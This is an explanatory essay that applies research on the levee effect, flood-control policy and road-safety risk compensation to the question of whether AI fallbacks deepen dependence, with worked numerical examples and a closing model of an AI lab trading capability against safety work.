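# The levee effect and risk compensation as a model for AI dependence

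## The question and the arithmetic behind it

On 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, had outages within the same few hours. All three recovered that day. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), no public information confirmed a common cause.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, advised teams to keep a backup that runs on separate infrastructure and to test it before they need it. Two months later, Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, described how the scope of disaster recovery had widened. It used to mean restoring a firm's applications, infrastructure and data, but with AI it also includes prompts, configurations and outside models that the firm cannot restore itself.

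Two older bodies of research give a reason to ask how such backups would affect the people who have them. Flood researchers use the term "levee effect" for their finding that levees can encourage building on the land behind them, so that floods come less often but the worst ones cost more. Researchers on road safety and other hazards describe risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risk. If either pattern applies to AI, arrangements that make AI safer to rely on would also lead people to rely on it more, perhaps until they could no longer do without it. No study appears to test the levee effect on AI directly, so much of the argument rests on analogy, which is easy to get wrong unless the terms are defined first.

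### Terms

*Exposure* is whatever a failure of the protection would harm, such as the people and houses behind a levee or the work a firm has handed to an AI system. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the protection in place, since a high enough flood can top any levee. The *offset* is the share of a protection's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. If a levee is expected to save a town $9m a year, but new building behind it reduces the saving to $6m, the offset is a third. An offset can be partial, full or more than full. If it is more than full, the town's expected losses are higher with the levee than without it.

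*Delegation* means handing a task or decision to an AI system. *AI dependence* is delegation that has become hard or impossible to reverse. A translation agency that sends every draft through an AI system, but could return to human drafting next week without much difficulty, delegates a lot but depends little on AI. A clinic that delegates only one task depends on AI for that task if its staff have forgotten how to do it. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) make the same distinction in a mathematical model, with one variable for how much people delegate and another for how much they can still do themselves.

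### Three kinds of fallback

A *fallback* is any arrangement that takes over or limits the damage when an AI system fails. There are three distinct kinds, and the levee question may have a different answer for each.

A *failover* switches automatically from a failed AI system to another machine. Jozefiak (2026), in *My AI Agent's $20 Fallback Mechanism*, describes one built by hand for an AI agent that works overnight. Jozefiak keeps $20 of credit with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. When the usual provider's models all fail, the agent sends its request through OpenRouter instead. The same $20 also pays for abilities that Jozefiak deliberately keeps off the main system, so the mechanism is described as half insurance and half extension. This is one practitioner's account and proves nothing general, but it is a small example of spare capacity that does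 not sit idle. A failover's substitute may also be down. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that even unrelated failures can hurt a firm much as a shared one would, if the firm's whole plan is to switch among a few outside providers.

A *human fallback* consists of people who can do the work themselves when the AI cannot. Airline pilots are a familiar example. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended more manual flying during quiet stretches of cruise, which Park and colleagues interpret as a policy of practice. A human fallback doesn't need a second data centre, but it needs people who have stayed in practice.

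An *undo function* reverses or contains what an AI system has already done. A saved copy of a private file lets its owner restore the file after an agent has edited it badly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact restoration:

- Someone or something must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore it must already have the power to do so, without another person's help.
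- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A public message fails the last condition because its readers may remember it after the agent deletes it. Even restoring the old copy of the file can erase a colleague's later edits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously and keep a memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had one that could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

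Of the three, a failover most resembles a levee because it makes harmful failures rarer without reducing the harm from each one. An undo function is closer to raising a house on stilts, since it reduces the harm from each error but doesn't make errors rarer. A human fallback also reduces the harm from each failure, and it is the only one of the three that preserves the option of taking the work back from the AI.

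The three can help or hinder one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a hopeful case in which measures to build resilience in different domains reinforce each other. Simulations by Park and colleagues suggest a less hopeful one. In their model, occasional AI failures force people to practise, and human ability ends up lowest when the AI never fails. A very good failover could therefore weaken the human fallback. This effect follows from the model's equations, but nobody has yet observed it in a workplace.

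### A levee in numbers

A hypothetical town on a river has a one in 10 chance each year of a flood that destroys $100m of property, so its expected loss, the average over many years, is $10m a year. The town builds a levee, which cuts the yearly chance of a damaging flood to one in 100. If nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to $1m a year, a saving of $9m a year. But because the land is now safer, builders move in, and the value of the property behind the levee grows by half. A flood that tops the levee will now destroy $150m, so the expected loss is $1.5m a year. The new building has offset $0.5m of the $9m yearly saving, or about 6%.

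| Situation | Yearly chance of a damaging flood | Loss when it comes | Expected loss per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 10 | $100m | $10m | none |
| Levee, same property | 1 in 100 | $100m | $1m | 0% |
| Levee, property up by half | 1 in 100 | $150m | $1.5m | about 6% |
| Levee, ten times the property | 1 in 100 | $1,000m | $10m | 100% |

The town's exposure would have to grow tenfold to cancel the gain. In general, if a protection makes damaging events *r* times rarer and the loss from each one becomes *g* times as large, the offset (the share of the gain cancelled) is (*g* − 1) / (*r* − 1). In the town, *r* is 10 and *g* is 1.5, so the offset is 0.5 / 9, or about 6%.

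Under this rule, it takes less growth in property to offset a weaker protection. If the levee had only halved the chance of a flood, the same growth would have cancelled half of the gain, and a doubling of property would have cancelled all of it.

Averages also don't show what the town would experience. Over 30 years without the levee, it should expect three floods and has only about a 4% chance of having none. With the levee, it has about a 74% chance of having none, in which case the levee would look like an unbroken success. Otherwise, the town would have a flood that cost 50% more than any before it. Whether that is a good trade depends on more than the expected loss, because a town that can borrow enough to recover from a $100m loss may not recover from one of $150m.

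The example is simplified. A flood that tops a levee is likely to be bigger than the ones the levee holds back, so the loss could exceed $100m even if nobody built anything new. The example also counts only losses, not the value of the new houses and shops to the people in them. A town might knowingly accept an extra $0.5m a year of expected loss to have them, so an offset doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake.

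### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says a levee backfired could mean that exposure rose, that part of the gain was lost, that all of it was lost, or that rare losses grew. Readers can easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

The most modest of the four claims is that *exposure rises*. In the town, property grew from $100m to $150m. The AI version is that an organisation with a fallback delegates more tasks, or more important ones, than it would have without the fallback. An increase in delegation after a firm installs a failover does not establish this, since delegation might have grown just as fast without one.

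Once exposure has risen, it follows almost automatically that *part of the gain is lost*, as long as some risk remains and the added property or work is about as fragile as the old. For AI, this means some of the expected reduction in harm disappears because more delegated work can go wrong. The loss can be too small to matter much, as when an offset of 6% leaves 94% of the benefit.

The claim that *all of the gain is lost* is far stronger. Applied to AI, it means that an organisation with a fallback should expect at least as much harm from AI failures as before it had one. If the fallback protects as well as the levee in the example, the loss from each failure would have to grow tenfold. Evidence that firms delegate 50% more would fall far short of showing this.

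For AI, *rare losses grow* means that a failure which defeats the fallback does more harm than the same failure would have done before. The size of the offset doesn't determine whether this happens. In the town, the worst flood became 50% more costly even though the expected loss fell by 85%, so the levee could still have been worth building.

The same rule applies to AI systems, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a firm's AI service is down for 1% of working hours, and the firm adds a second provider with the same record. If the two fail independently, both are down for only 0.01% of hours. Harmful outages are then 100 times rarer, and no plausible growth in delegation would cancel the gain. But if one outage in ten hits both providers at once, both are down for about 0.11% of hours, and harmful outages are only about nine times rarer. The second provider still helps a great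 deal, but a firm that delegated more because it expected a 100-fold reduction has gained much less safety than it thinks.

The loss from each failure can also rise because staff lose the ability to do the work by hand. Suppose the firm delegates 50% more work, and each lost hour does twice as much damage as before because of this lost ability. Each failure then causes three times the original loss. With a fallback that makes failures ten times rarer, the offset is 2 / 9, or about 22%, compared with 6% from the added delegation alone. People's skills might weaken through disuse, but the flood example has no equivalent, because a house behind a levee does not become more fragile through years of staying dry. None of the four claims is yet about AI dependence, because a firm could delegate three times as much work behind a good failover and still be able to take it back.

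There are three main views on how fallbacks affect dependence on AI. The first is that they would deepen it, much as levees encouraged people to build on floodplains. The second is that they make reliance on AI safer, because people offset only part of the added protection by relying on AI more. The third is that dependence grows for other reasons, such as competition and cost, whether or not anyone builds fallbacks, and that it could end in gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their work and decisions. These views differ on two questions of fact: whether fallbacks change how much people delegate, and whether people can later take the work back.

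## Why flood researchers say levees can raise losses

The view that fallbacks would deepen dependence on AI draws on an argument about flood control that the geographer Gilbert White made in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, his 1942 dissertation, which the University of Chicago published in 1945. White accepted that levees and dams stop ordinary floods, but argued that they also encourage building on the land they protect and leave people less ready for a larger flood. *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." A pamphlet by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that builds federal levees, credits White with showing that flood control can increase the damage floods do.

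By the late 1950s the United States had spent $4bn over 21 years on reducing flood danger, and White led a group that studied how much people had built on floodplains. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the group found the data "ill-related and confused". Some of the evidence still is.

Tobin, who gave the levee effect its name, wrote *The Levee Love Affair* (1995) after the Midwestern floods of 1993, when about 70% of the levees in the upper Midwest failed. Tobin granted that levees are cheap, easy to build and in many respects effective, but argued that relying on them can commit a place to ever more protection as more people and property gather behind them.

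*Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006), written after the hurricane flooded New Orleans in 2005, extends the argument beyond levees. In what Burby calls the safe development paradox, the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses in hazardous areas by trying to make them safer. Insurance and building codes can have this effect as well as levees, because they also make a hazardous place seem fit to build on. Burby also describes a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting vulnerability even though their own citizens suffer most in a disaster.

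### More building, less preparedness and higher water

In this argument, levees raise losses through two changes in behaviour, either of which can happen without the other. People build more, which raises exposure, and they prepare less. Those who have not seen a flood for 20 years may drop their insurance, or may never raise their floors or keep sandbags, so they lose more in the same flood than a prepared household would. This decline in preparedness is the closest parallel in flood research to people losing a skill because a machine has done the work for years.

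A levee can also make floods worse without changing anyone's behaviour. It keeps the river from spreading out, so the water in the channel rises higher and more of it flows onto neighbouring land. This hydraulic effect is separate from any false sense of safety, but studies of levees often measure the two together.

More building can also start a loop in which the added property behind the levee justifies the cost of a higher one, and the higher levee attracts more property. The higher water is another reason to raise the levee. The New Republic's *Can Floods Be Prevented?*, written after the Mississippi flood of 1927, described half a century in which bad floods came about every six years. Engineers raised the levees after each one, and almost every time the next flood broke through or went over the top.

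### A town and its river in equations

In *Socio-hydrology* (2013), Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues turned the argument into a small mathematical model of WetTown, an imaginary settlement on an imaginary river. The model has five main variables.

| Variable | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage (*F*) | Share of the town that a flood destroys, from 0 to 1 | Higher water raises it, and distance from the river lowers it |
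| Settlement size (*G*) | The town's area, which also stands for its wealth | It grows faster near the river and shrinks with flood damage and spending on levees |
| Distance (*D*) | How far the centre of the town lies from the river | It rises while people remember floods and falls as they forget |
| Levee height (*H*) | The level of protection | It rises after a flood if the town finds a levee worthwhile and affordable, then slowly decays |
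| Memory (*M*) | Awareness of flood risk | It jumps after a flood and fades by half in about 15 years |

The chain starts with a high water, *W*, measured as the height the river would reach without a levee. In the settings that Di Baldassarre and colleagues chose, a levee adds half its own height to later high waters. The river floods the town if *W* + 0.5*H* is greater than *H*, and the damage is then

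*F* = 1 − exp[−(*W* + 0.5*H*) / (0.01 × *D*)]

For example, WetTown begins as a village 2,000 metres from the river with no levee. A high water of 10 metres destroys 39% of it. The town then builds an 11-metre levee, 10% higher than that water. The levee keeps out every high water that would have stayed below 5.5 metres without it, which may be most of them. But when the 10-metre water returns, the levee pushes it up to 15.5 metres, and it goes over the top. The town loses 54% if it has stayed where it was, and 79% if it has moved to within 1,000 metres of the river. It then raises the levee to about 16 metres, but if the same water came a third time, the higher levee would push it up to 18 metres and it would go over the top again.

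In the model, people want to live near the river because trade makes them richer there, and only the memory of floods keeps them from moving closer. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite interviews with 400 residents of flood-prone areas, of whom 90% named past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk and only 5% named official information. The model also assumes that raising a levee halves the shock of a flood, since people feel that someone has dealt with the problem. With these settings, a village that has lost 39% of itself and built nothing keeps moving away from the river for about 15 years. A village that has raised its levee starts moving back after about three. From then on, each year without a flood weakens the memory further.

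The loop between property and protection comes from the rule for building levees. WetTown raises its levee only if the flood did more damage than the work would cost and the town has enough wealth left to pay. Damage is proportional to the town's size, but the cost of a levee is proportional to the length of the town's edge, which grows with the square root of its size. When a town becomes four times as large, the same flood does four times the damage, while the levee costs only twice as much. Growth can therefore make a levee worth building where it previously wasn't.

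Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model over 2,000 years with cheap, moderately priced and very expensive levees. With cheap levees, WetTown builds after the first flood. With very expensive ones it never builds, so every high water floods it but does only moderate damage. With moderately priced levees, the town cannot afford to build until about year 700. Until then, its floods match those of the town that never builds. Afterwards, many of the small floods disappear, but some of the remaining ones are far worse because the town has moved closer to the river, the water rises higher and people have forgotten earlier floods.

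Whether levees leave a town better or worse off depends on how well they last, even if the town behaves the same way. If they lose half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grows least of the three. If they lose only about 5%, it grows most, even though its rare floods hit harder.

The paper presents the model as "an educated hypothesis" about human-flood systems in general and rules out using it to predict what will happen in a particular place. The model treats the town as a single unit, without poor residents who cannot afford to move or rich ones who profit from staying. Its settings are illustrative, and its equations assume that people tend to move towards the river and forget past floods. The model does show that a few ordinary assumptions are enough to turn frequent small floods into rare large ones. A later version suggested that societies that respond by moving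 away tend to suffer less as floods become more frequent (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015, *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*).

Occhiobello, on the Po River in Italy, fits the pattern. Its population grew as engineers raised the levees, until a levee failed in 1951 and a disastrous flood drove people out. Engineers then built higher levees, and the population grew again. Domeneghetti and colleagues studied the Po's protected floodplains more widely and found that towns had expanded there, but they could not establish that the levees were the cause.

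### Governments that cannot promise to stop

Everyone in WetTown is a little forgetful, but the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a floodplain can fill with houses even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose it would be best for nobody to build on a certain floodplain, but that once houses stand there, protecting them is worth the cost. If the government announced that it would never build a levee, developers would not believe it, because they know it will want to protect the houses once people live there. So the developers build houses, and the government then builds the levee.

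Allan Hsiao, an economist, applied this reasoning to Jakarta, a city of about 32 million people where flooding is getting worse and the government has proposed a sea wall. According to *Sea Level Rise* (Balboni and Hsiao, 2023), 35% of the city will lie below sea level by 2050, and the wall could cost up to $40bn. Their lecture slides use a simplified model with two periods and two places to build, the coast and inland. In the first period, developers decide where to build. They pay for the buildings but not for the defences, which are publicly funded. In the second, the government decides how much coast to defend, and every building already there makes defence more valuable. Developers anticipate this, so they build too much on the coast and too little inland.

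The remedy is for the government to commit itself in advance or to regulate building, but Balboni and Hsiao explain why neither is easy. Today's government can force a future one to defend the coast by letting people build there, since the future government can't stop building that has already happened. Cities can force national governments to defend the coast in the same way, and coastal residents can force cities to.

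For the full study, *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (2023), Hsiao estimated a detailed model of development and flood risk in the city. The study reports "severe lock-in" that limits migration inland even over the long run, and finds that incentives to settle inland reduce it. These results come from a model fitted to data, since nobody can observe how Jakarta would have developed if its government had kept its word. The decision about the sea wall is still open. The Jakarta Post's *The giant sea wall project* (2026) described both concern about who would pay for the wall's long-term maintenance and calls for a different strategy that would include consulting the affected communities.

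Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, fitted a model to eight decades of US census data and simulated two policymakers. One can commit to a future policy, and builds a levee system but lets it gradually wear out, because a promise to maintain it would draw more people onto the floodplain. The other cannot commit and builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move in.

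This version of the argument matters most for the question of dependence because it concerns how hard it is to go back. It also implies that telling people the true risk of flooding changes little, because they build behind levees correctly expecting the government to protect them. Better information should help if they instead build because they misjudge the danger.

### What happened behind real levees

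The best evidence on building comes from the United States, where thousands of levees were built at different times. In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared new housing in areas that gained a levee with new housing in areas without one, before and after the levees were built. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a count of houses behind levees, which would include growth that would have happened anyway.

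But a higher growth rate adds to the total amount of housing only gradually. If housing in an area would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, a rate 50% higher is 3% a year. After ten years the area would have about 10% more housing than it otherwise would, which would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of a levee that makes floods ten times rarer. After 30 years it would have about a third more. Georgic and Klaiber found that the extra development lasted for decades but shrank over time, and concluded that it may *partially* offset further investment in levees.

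*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is broader than the first study but uses a looser method. It combined records of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use data, aligned by the year each levee was built. The researchers then tested whether urban land behind a levee expanded faster after construction than urban land in the surrounding county. On average it did, most strongly in the central and western states, but in some counties urban growth slowed after the levee was built. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only the spread of towns, and that a fuller definition of the levee effect would include the flood risk to those towns.

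Not every careful study finds more people behind levees. Besides running simulations, Ouazad and Kahn compared neighbourhoods on either side of the boundaries of protected areas after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which led to levees protecting about 5% of US land. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose or fell depending on how they set up the comparison. Where builders cannot easily add housing, a levee may mostly raise the price of existing homes and change who lives in them.

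Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied repeat sales of homes near levees that the Corps built after 1990. Protected homes gained about 3% in value, while unprotected homes nearby lost about 1% because the levees sent more water toward them. The gains totaled $862m and the losses $631m, so the levees moved much of the risk elsewhere rather than removing it. Costs exceeded benefits for most of the projects whose construction costs Bradt and Aldy could find. That is a reason to doubt that the levees were good investments, but it doesn't show that they increased flood losses.

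Most of this research comes from rich countries. Bangladesh offers a useful comparison because areas with different levels of protection have existed side by side on the Jamuna River floodplain since the 1960s. Ferdous and colleagues found that people and assets had accumulated faster in the areas with levees, which then came to depend on ever higher ones. They also found that rare disasters did more harm in protected areas than in unprotected ones. However, the government may have chosen to protect the places with the best prospects, so the levees may not account for all of the difference between areas.

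The closest thing to a full account of losses is a study of the Sny Island levee district, on the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri. Nicholas Pinter of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues modelled floods of four sizes, from one expected every two years to one expected every 400, with and without the levees, and included the chance of a levee failing. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that the levees prevent about $51m of damage a year, mostly to farming and some low-lying property. But the expected damage is higher with the levees than without for up to a third of the homes behind them and 22% of the commercial buildings.

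Both results can be true because the levee helps some buildings and harms others. A house on slightly higher ground may escape most natural floods, so it gains little from the levee, but a sudden breach can still wreck it. The reported cause is that levees fail catastrophically, which can do harm even if nobody has built or behaved differently. Sny Island is therefore good evidence that a protection can make some people worse off, but weaker evidence for the levee effect, which results from a change in behaviour.

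### Rules on building, and the land they leave out

If people respond to levees by building more, governments can restrict construction on floodplains. White had called for more use of zoning, building restrictions and raised or flood-proofed houses. According to the National Academies, these ideas led to the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968, which offered federally backed insurance to communities that controlled how people used floodplain land.

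The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, often called the 100-year floodplain. Longenecker (2019) explains in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* that a community joining the National Flood Insurance Program must adopt and enforce an ordinance that reduces the flood risk to new construction in that area. Coverage was voluntary when it began in 1969. A 1973 law required insurance for properties in the area that had federally backed mortgages, which gave owners and lenders a reason to care where FEMA drew the boundary.

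Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect in the United States weakened and then reversed after the late 1970s, and they link the change to regulation and legislation. The timing fits the rules of 1968 and 1973, but it does not prove that the rules were responsible, because other things changed too. According to Bradt and Aldy, the Corps built most of its levees in the middle of the century, with a peak in the 1960s, so the later levees were fewer and may have protected a different kind of place.

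Flood regulations can also contribute to the problem. If a levee meets the standard for holding back the 100-year flood, FEMA can accredit it and treat the land behind it as outside the regulated floodplain. Owners there no longer have to buy flood insurance, and new houses no longer have to meet the stricter building rules, though both requirements ought to restrain the levee effect. Longenecker studied residential property in eight US cities and found that levees were associated with more property value at risk, and with greater vulnerability because accreditation cancelled the insurance requirement. People can therefore become less prepared without feeling any safer, because the law requires less of them.

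Natomas, a low-lying area north of Sacramento, shows how hard it can be to restore floodplain rules later. Pinter calls its defences a "field-of-dreams levee", according to UC Davis, because they were built around largely empty floodplain and then drew in billions of dollars of building. When the levees lost their certification in the 1990s, FEMA's normal policy would have been to map the land as though they did not exist. Instead, according to Longenecker, the agency created a new kind of flood zone under pressure from local and state interests. Pinter suggests that a levee is appropriate if what it protects is concentrated, valuable and already there.

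A floodplain boundary on a map can have a similar effect even without a levee. Georgina Sanchez of North Carolina State University and colleagues compared flood maps for more than 2,300 counties with past and projected development. ASFPM's *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* reports that up to 24% of all US development lies within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain, and that this number is projected to grow until at least 2060 unless policy changes. Sanchez explains that a home just outside the boundary has the view of the water without the insurance bill or the building requirements. Some of the clustering would surely exist without any maps, because people like to live near water and towns grew up along rivers. But the risk also extends past the boundary, and Longenecker cites a FEMA figure that about a quarter of US flood losses occur outside the regulated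 floodplain.

Burby argues that local governments, which decide what gets built, can reduce disaster losses by preparing comprehensive plans that take hazards seriously. The obstacle is the local government paradox, which later research gives some support. Malecha and colleagues found that district and municipal plans favoured development and resisted risk reduction more than regional or state policies did. Local officials gain tax revenue from new building, while the national government pays for much of the protection and recovery.

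### Forty studies and the claim they rarely test

The best overview of the field is a systematic review that searched two databases for English-language articles published up to the end of 2023. It found 40 case studies of the levee effect or the safe development paradox in floods and related hazards. It counted 30 of the 40 (75%) as confirming the pattern, one as refuting it and two as inconclusive. The remaining seven mentioned the pattern without directly assessing it, so 30 of the 33 studies that did assess it were counted as confirming it.

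That tally is high partly because of how the review was done. The reviewers took their search terms from earlier work on the levee effect, so they may have missed studies that found no such effect and didn't use those terms. They also counted cases where a community was already working to reduce the problem as confirmations. About 40% of the studies looked only at exposure or at the hazard itself. The reviewers warn that this can overstate the effect, because a growing town may also have raised its houses and prepared its residents. It can also understate the effect, because people in a town that has not grown may have stopped preparing.

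The single refutation comes from Brisbane, Australia, where a dam did not make the people living below it feel safe. They remembered earlier disasters and kept taking precautions. This is good evidence that protection does not always make people complacent, and it fits the importance that Di Baldassarre and colleagues give to memory. It is much weaker evidence about building, because the same study found that people had settled below the dam after the authorities gave assurances of safety. In one of the inconclusive studies, residents of a protected area thought their risk was low but were no less likely to have insurance and emergency plans.

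How long the memory lasts is less certain. *The failed-levee effect*, a study of population growth after floods, examined a stretch of the Mississippi that flooded in 1993. Growth slowed just after the flood and sped up about a decade later, much as expected from the model, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The study also found that, across all US counties, those with more flood damage had faster population growth. Growing places have more to damage, so this does not show that floods attract people, but it gives no sign that they reliably drive people away.

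Fewer studies support the stronger claims. Nineteen of the 40 studies found more development in protected areas, and eleven found less preparedness or a false sense of safety. Only nine found greater damage, all of it from rare disasters and some of it estimated rather than observed. The review has no category for studies showing that total expected losses rose. Such a study would have to estimate the chance and cost of floods of every size, both for the town that grew up behind the levee and for the town that would have existed without it. Pinter's team came closest by estimating yearly losses at Sny Island with and without the levees, and found that the total was lower with them.

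## Whether people use up safety gains by taking more risk

Risk compensation is easier to test on roads than behind levees, because a driver can respond to better protection within minutes, while it can take decades to see whether people build behind a levee. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the research, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Drivers would soon learn how quickly they could stop and would leave themselves less room.

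### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began requiring safety equipment in cars, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman wanted to know how many lives the rules had saved. He took US accident data from 1947 to 1972 and used the years before the rules to estimate how the death rate depended on alcohol, income, speed, young drivers, the cost of an accident and a trend over time. From these estimates he projected what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared it with the actual rate. He also compared states.

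Peltzman found no overall benefit. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Crashes had become less deadly for people in cars, but there were more crashes, and more pedestrians died. In a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious and described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in drivers' risk-taking.

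His explanation was that drivers want what he called driving intensity (speed, thrills and recklessness) and accept some danger to get it. Safety equipment makes intense driving less dangerous, so they do more of it, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. The theory doesn't determine how much more, so drivers might give up a little of their new safety or all of it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 crashes a year kill 40 drivers and ten pedestrians. New equipment then halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash. If nobody drives differently, 20 drivers and ten pedestrians will die, so the equipment saves 20 lives. If drivers take more risks and crash 1,200 times, 24 drivers and 12 pedestrians will die. The change in driving has cancelled six of the 20 lives saved, an offset of 30%. To cancel all 20, crashes would have to rise by two-thirds. About 33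 drivers and 17 pedestrians would then die, so drivers would still be safer than before, but more pedestrians would be killed.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on his projection of what the death rate would have been without the rules. If that projection was too low, a real benefit would disappear from the comparison. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* found his equations for changes over time too unstable to support predictions, and objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found that seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

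Other economists repeated Peltzman's analysis with more data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the period to 1981 and accounted for the weight of cars, the share of driving on rural roads and other factors. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model and found little or no offset.

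Years later, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still believes that regulation provokes an offsetting response, and says that his critics dispute only its size. That slightly overstates the support for his theory, since Garbacz found hardly any response.

Safety rules would still have some value even if drivers offset the entire safety gain by taking more risk. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, argued on Econlib that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. Henderson also noticed that he drove more carefully when the risk rose. When his young daughter wanted to undo her seat belt to fetch a book, he slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road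 more closely.

### Wilde's target level of risk

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist, made a much stronger claim. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk, the amount they will accept in exchange for what risky behaviour gets them, and that they adjust their behaviour to stay at it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes the theory as a loop. On the road, it runs like this:

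1. Drivers sense how much risk they are running.
2. They compare it with their target.
3. If they feel safer than they need to, they drive faster or less carefully. If they feel less safe, they take more care.
4. Everything that drivers do over a year produces that year's accidents.
5. The accidents change how risky driving feels, often after a delay, and the loop starts again.

A thermostat works in much the same way. Opening a window cools a house only until the heating catches up, and a lasting change in temperature requires turning the dial. In Wilde's theory, better brakes and wider lanes likewise lower the accident rate only for a while. To lower it for good, a government would have to change the level of risk people accept, for example by rewarding them for driving without accidents.

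The ILO Encyclopaedia also gives the hypothetical example of a cigarette half as deadly as today's. Smokers then smoke twice as many, so each smoker's risk of death stays the same. Fewer people quit and more people start, so deaths from smoking rise. But because people accept only so much risk overall, they cut back on other unhealthy habits until the total death rate from lifestyle is about the same as before.

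Wilde's prediction is about accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, and it allows accidents per kilometre to fall. If a new road halves accidents per kilometre but people drive twice as far in an hour, the hourly rate stays the same. Many road statistics count deaths per kilometre or mile, so a fall in them does not show whether Wilde is right.

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, arises when people take less care because someone else will pay for part of the damage and cannot see how careful they are. Car insurance can have this effect even though it doesn't make a crash less likely or less painful. In risk compensation, by contrast, a driver who follows more closely because of better brakes still risks getting hurt. The floodplain developers who expect the government to pay for a levee are a closer match for moral hazard than for risk compensation.

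| Theory | What people respond to | How much of the gain they cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Protection that makes risky behaviour less dangerous | Anything from none to more than all |
| Risk homeostasis | A gap between the risk they feel and their target | All of it in the long run, unless the target changes |
| Moral hazard | Someone else paying for part of the loss | No fixed amount |

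Researchers sometimes confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, a systematic review, attributes the idea of a target level of risk to Peltzman, whose model doesn't need one. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* treats compensation as a pattern of behaviour and homeostasis as a mental mechanism that might produce it. Evidence that people took more risk after getting better protection therefore doesn't show, on its own, that they have a target.

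### How more safety can do harm

A simple model of an AI lab shows how an offset of any size can arise without a target. People outside the lab first do an amount of safety work, *S*. The lab then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The result is either a catastrophe or survival, and the chance of survival is

*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*)

The probability of survival, *P*, falls with capability, *C*, and rises with safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the AI. It therefore chooses *C* to maximize *P* × (*C* + *k*).

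Increasing *C* raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab should keep raising *C* until the two rates are equal, which happens when *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, the risk is never worth taking, so the lab deploys nothing. The table shows the results when *k* is 1 and *C* cannot go above 3.

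| Safety work (*S*) | What the lab chooses (*C*) | Chance of survival (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |

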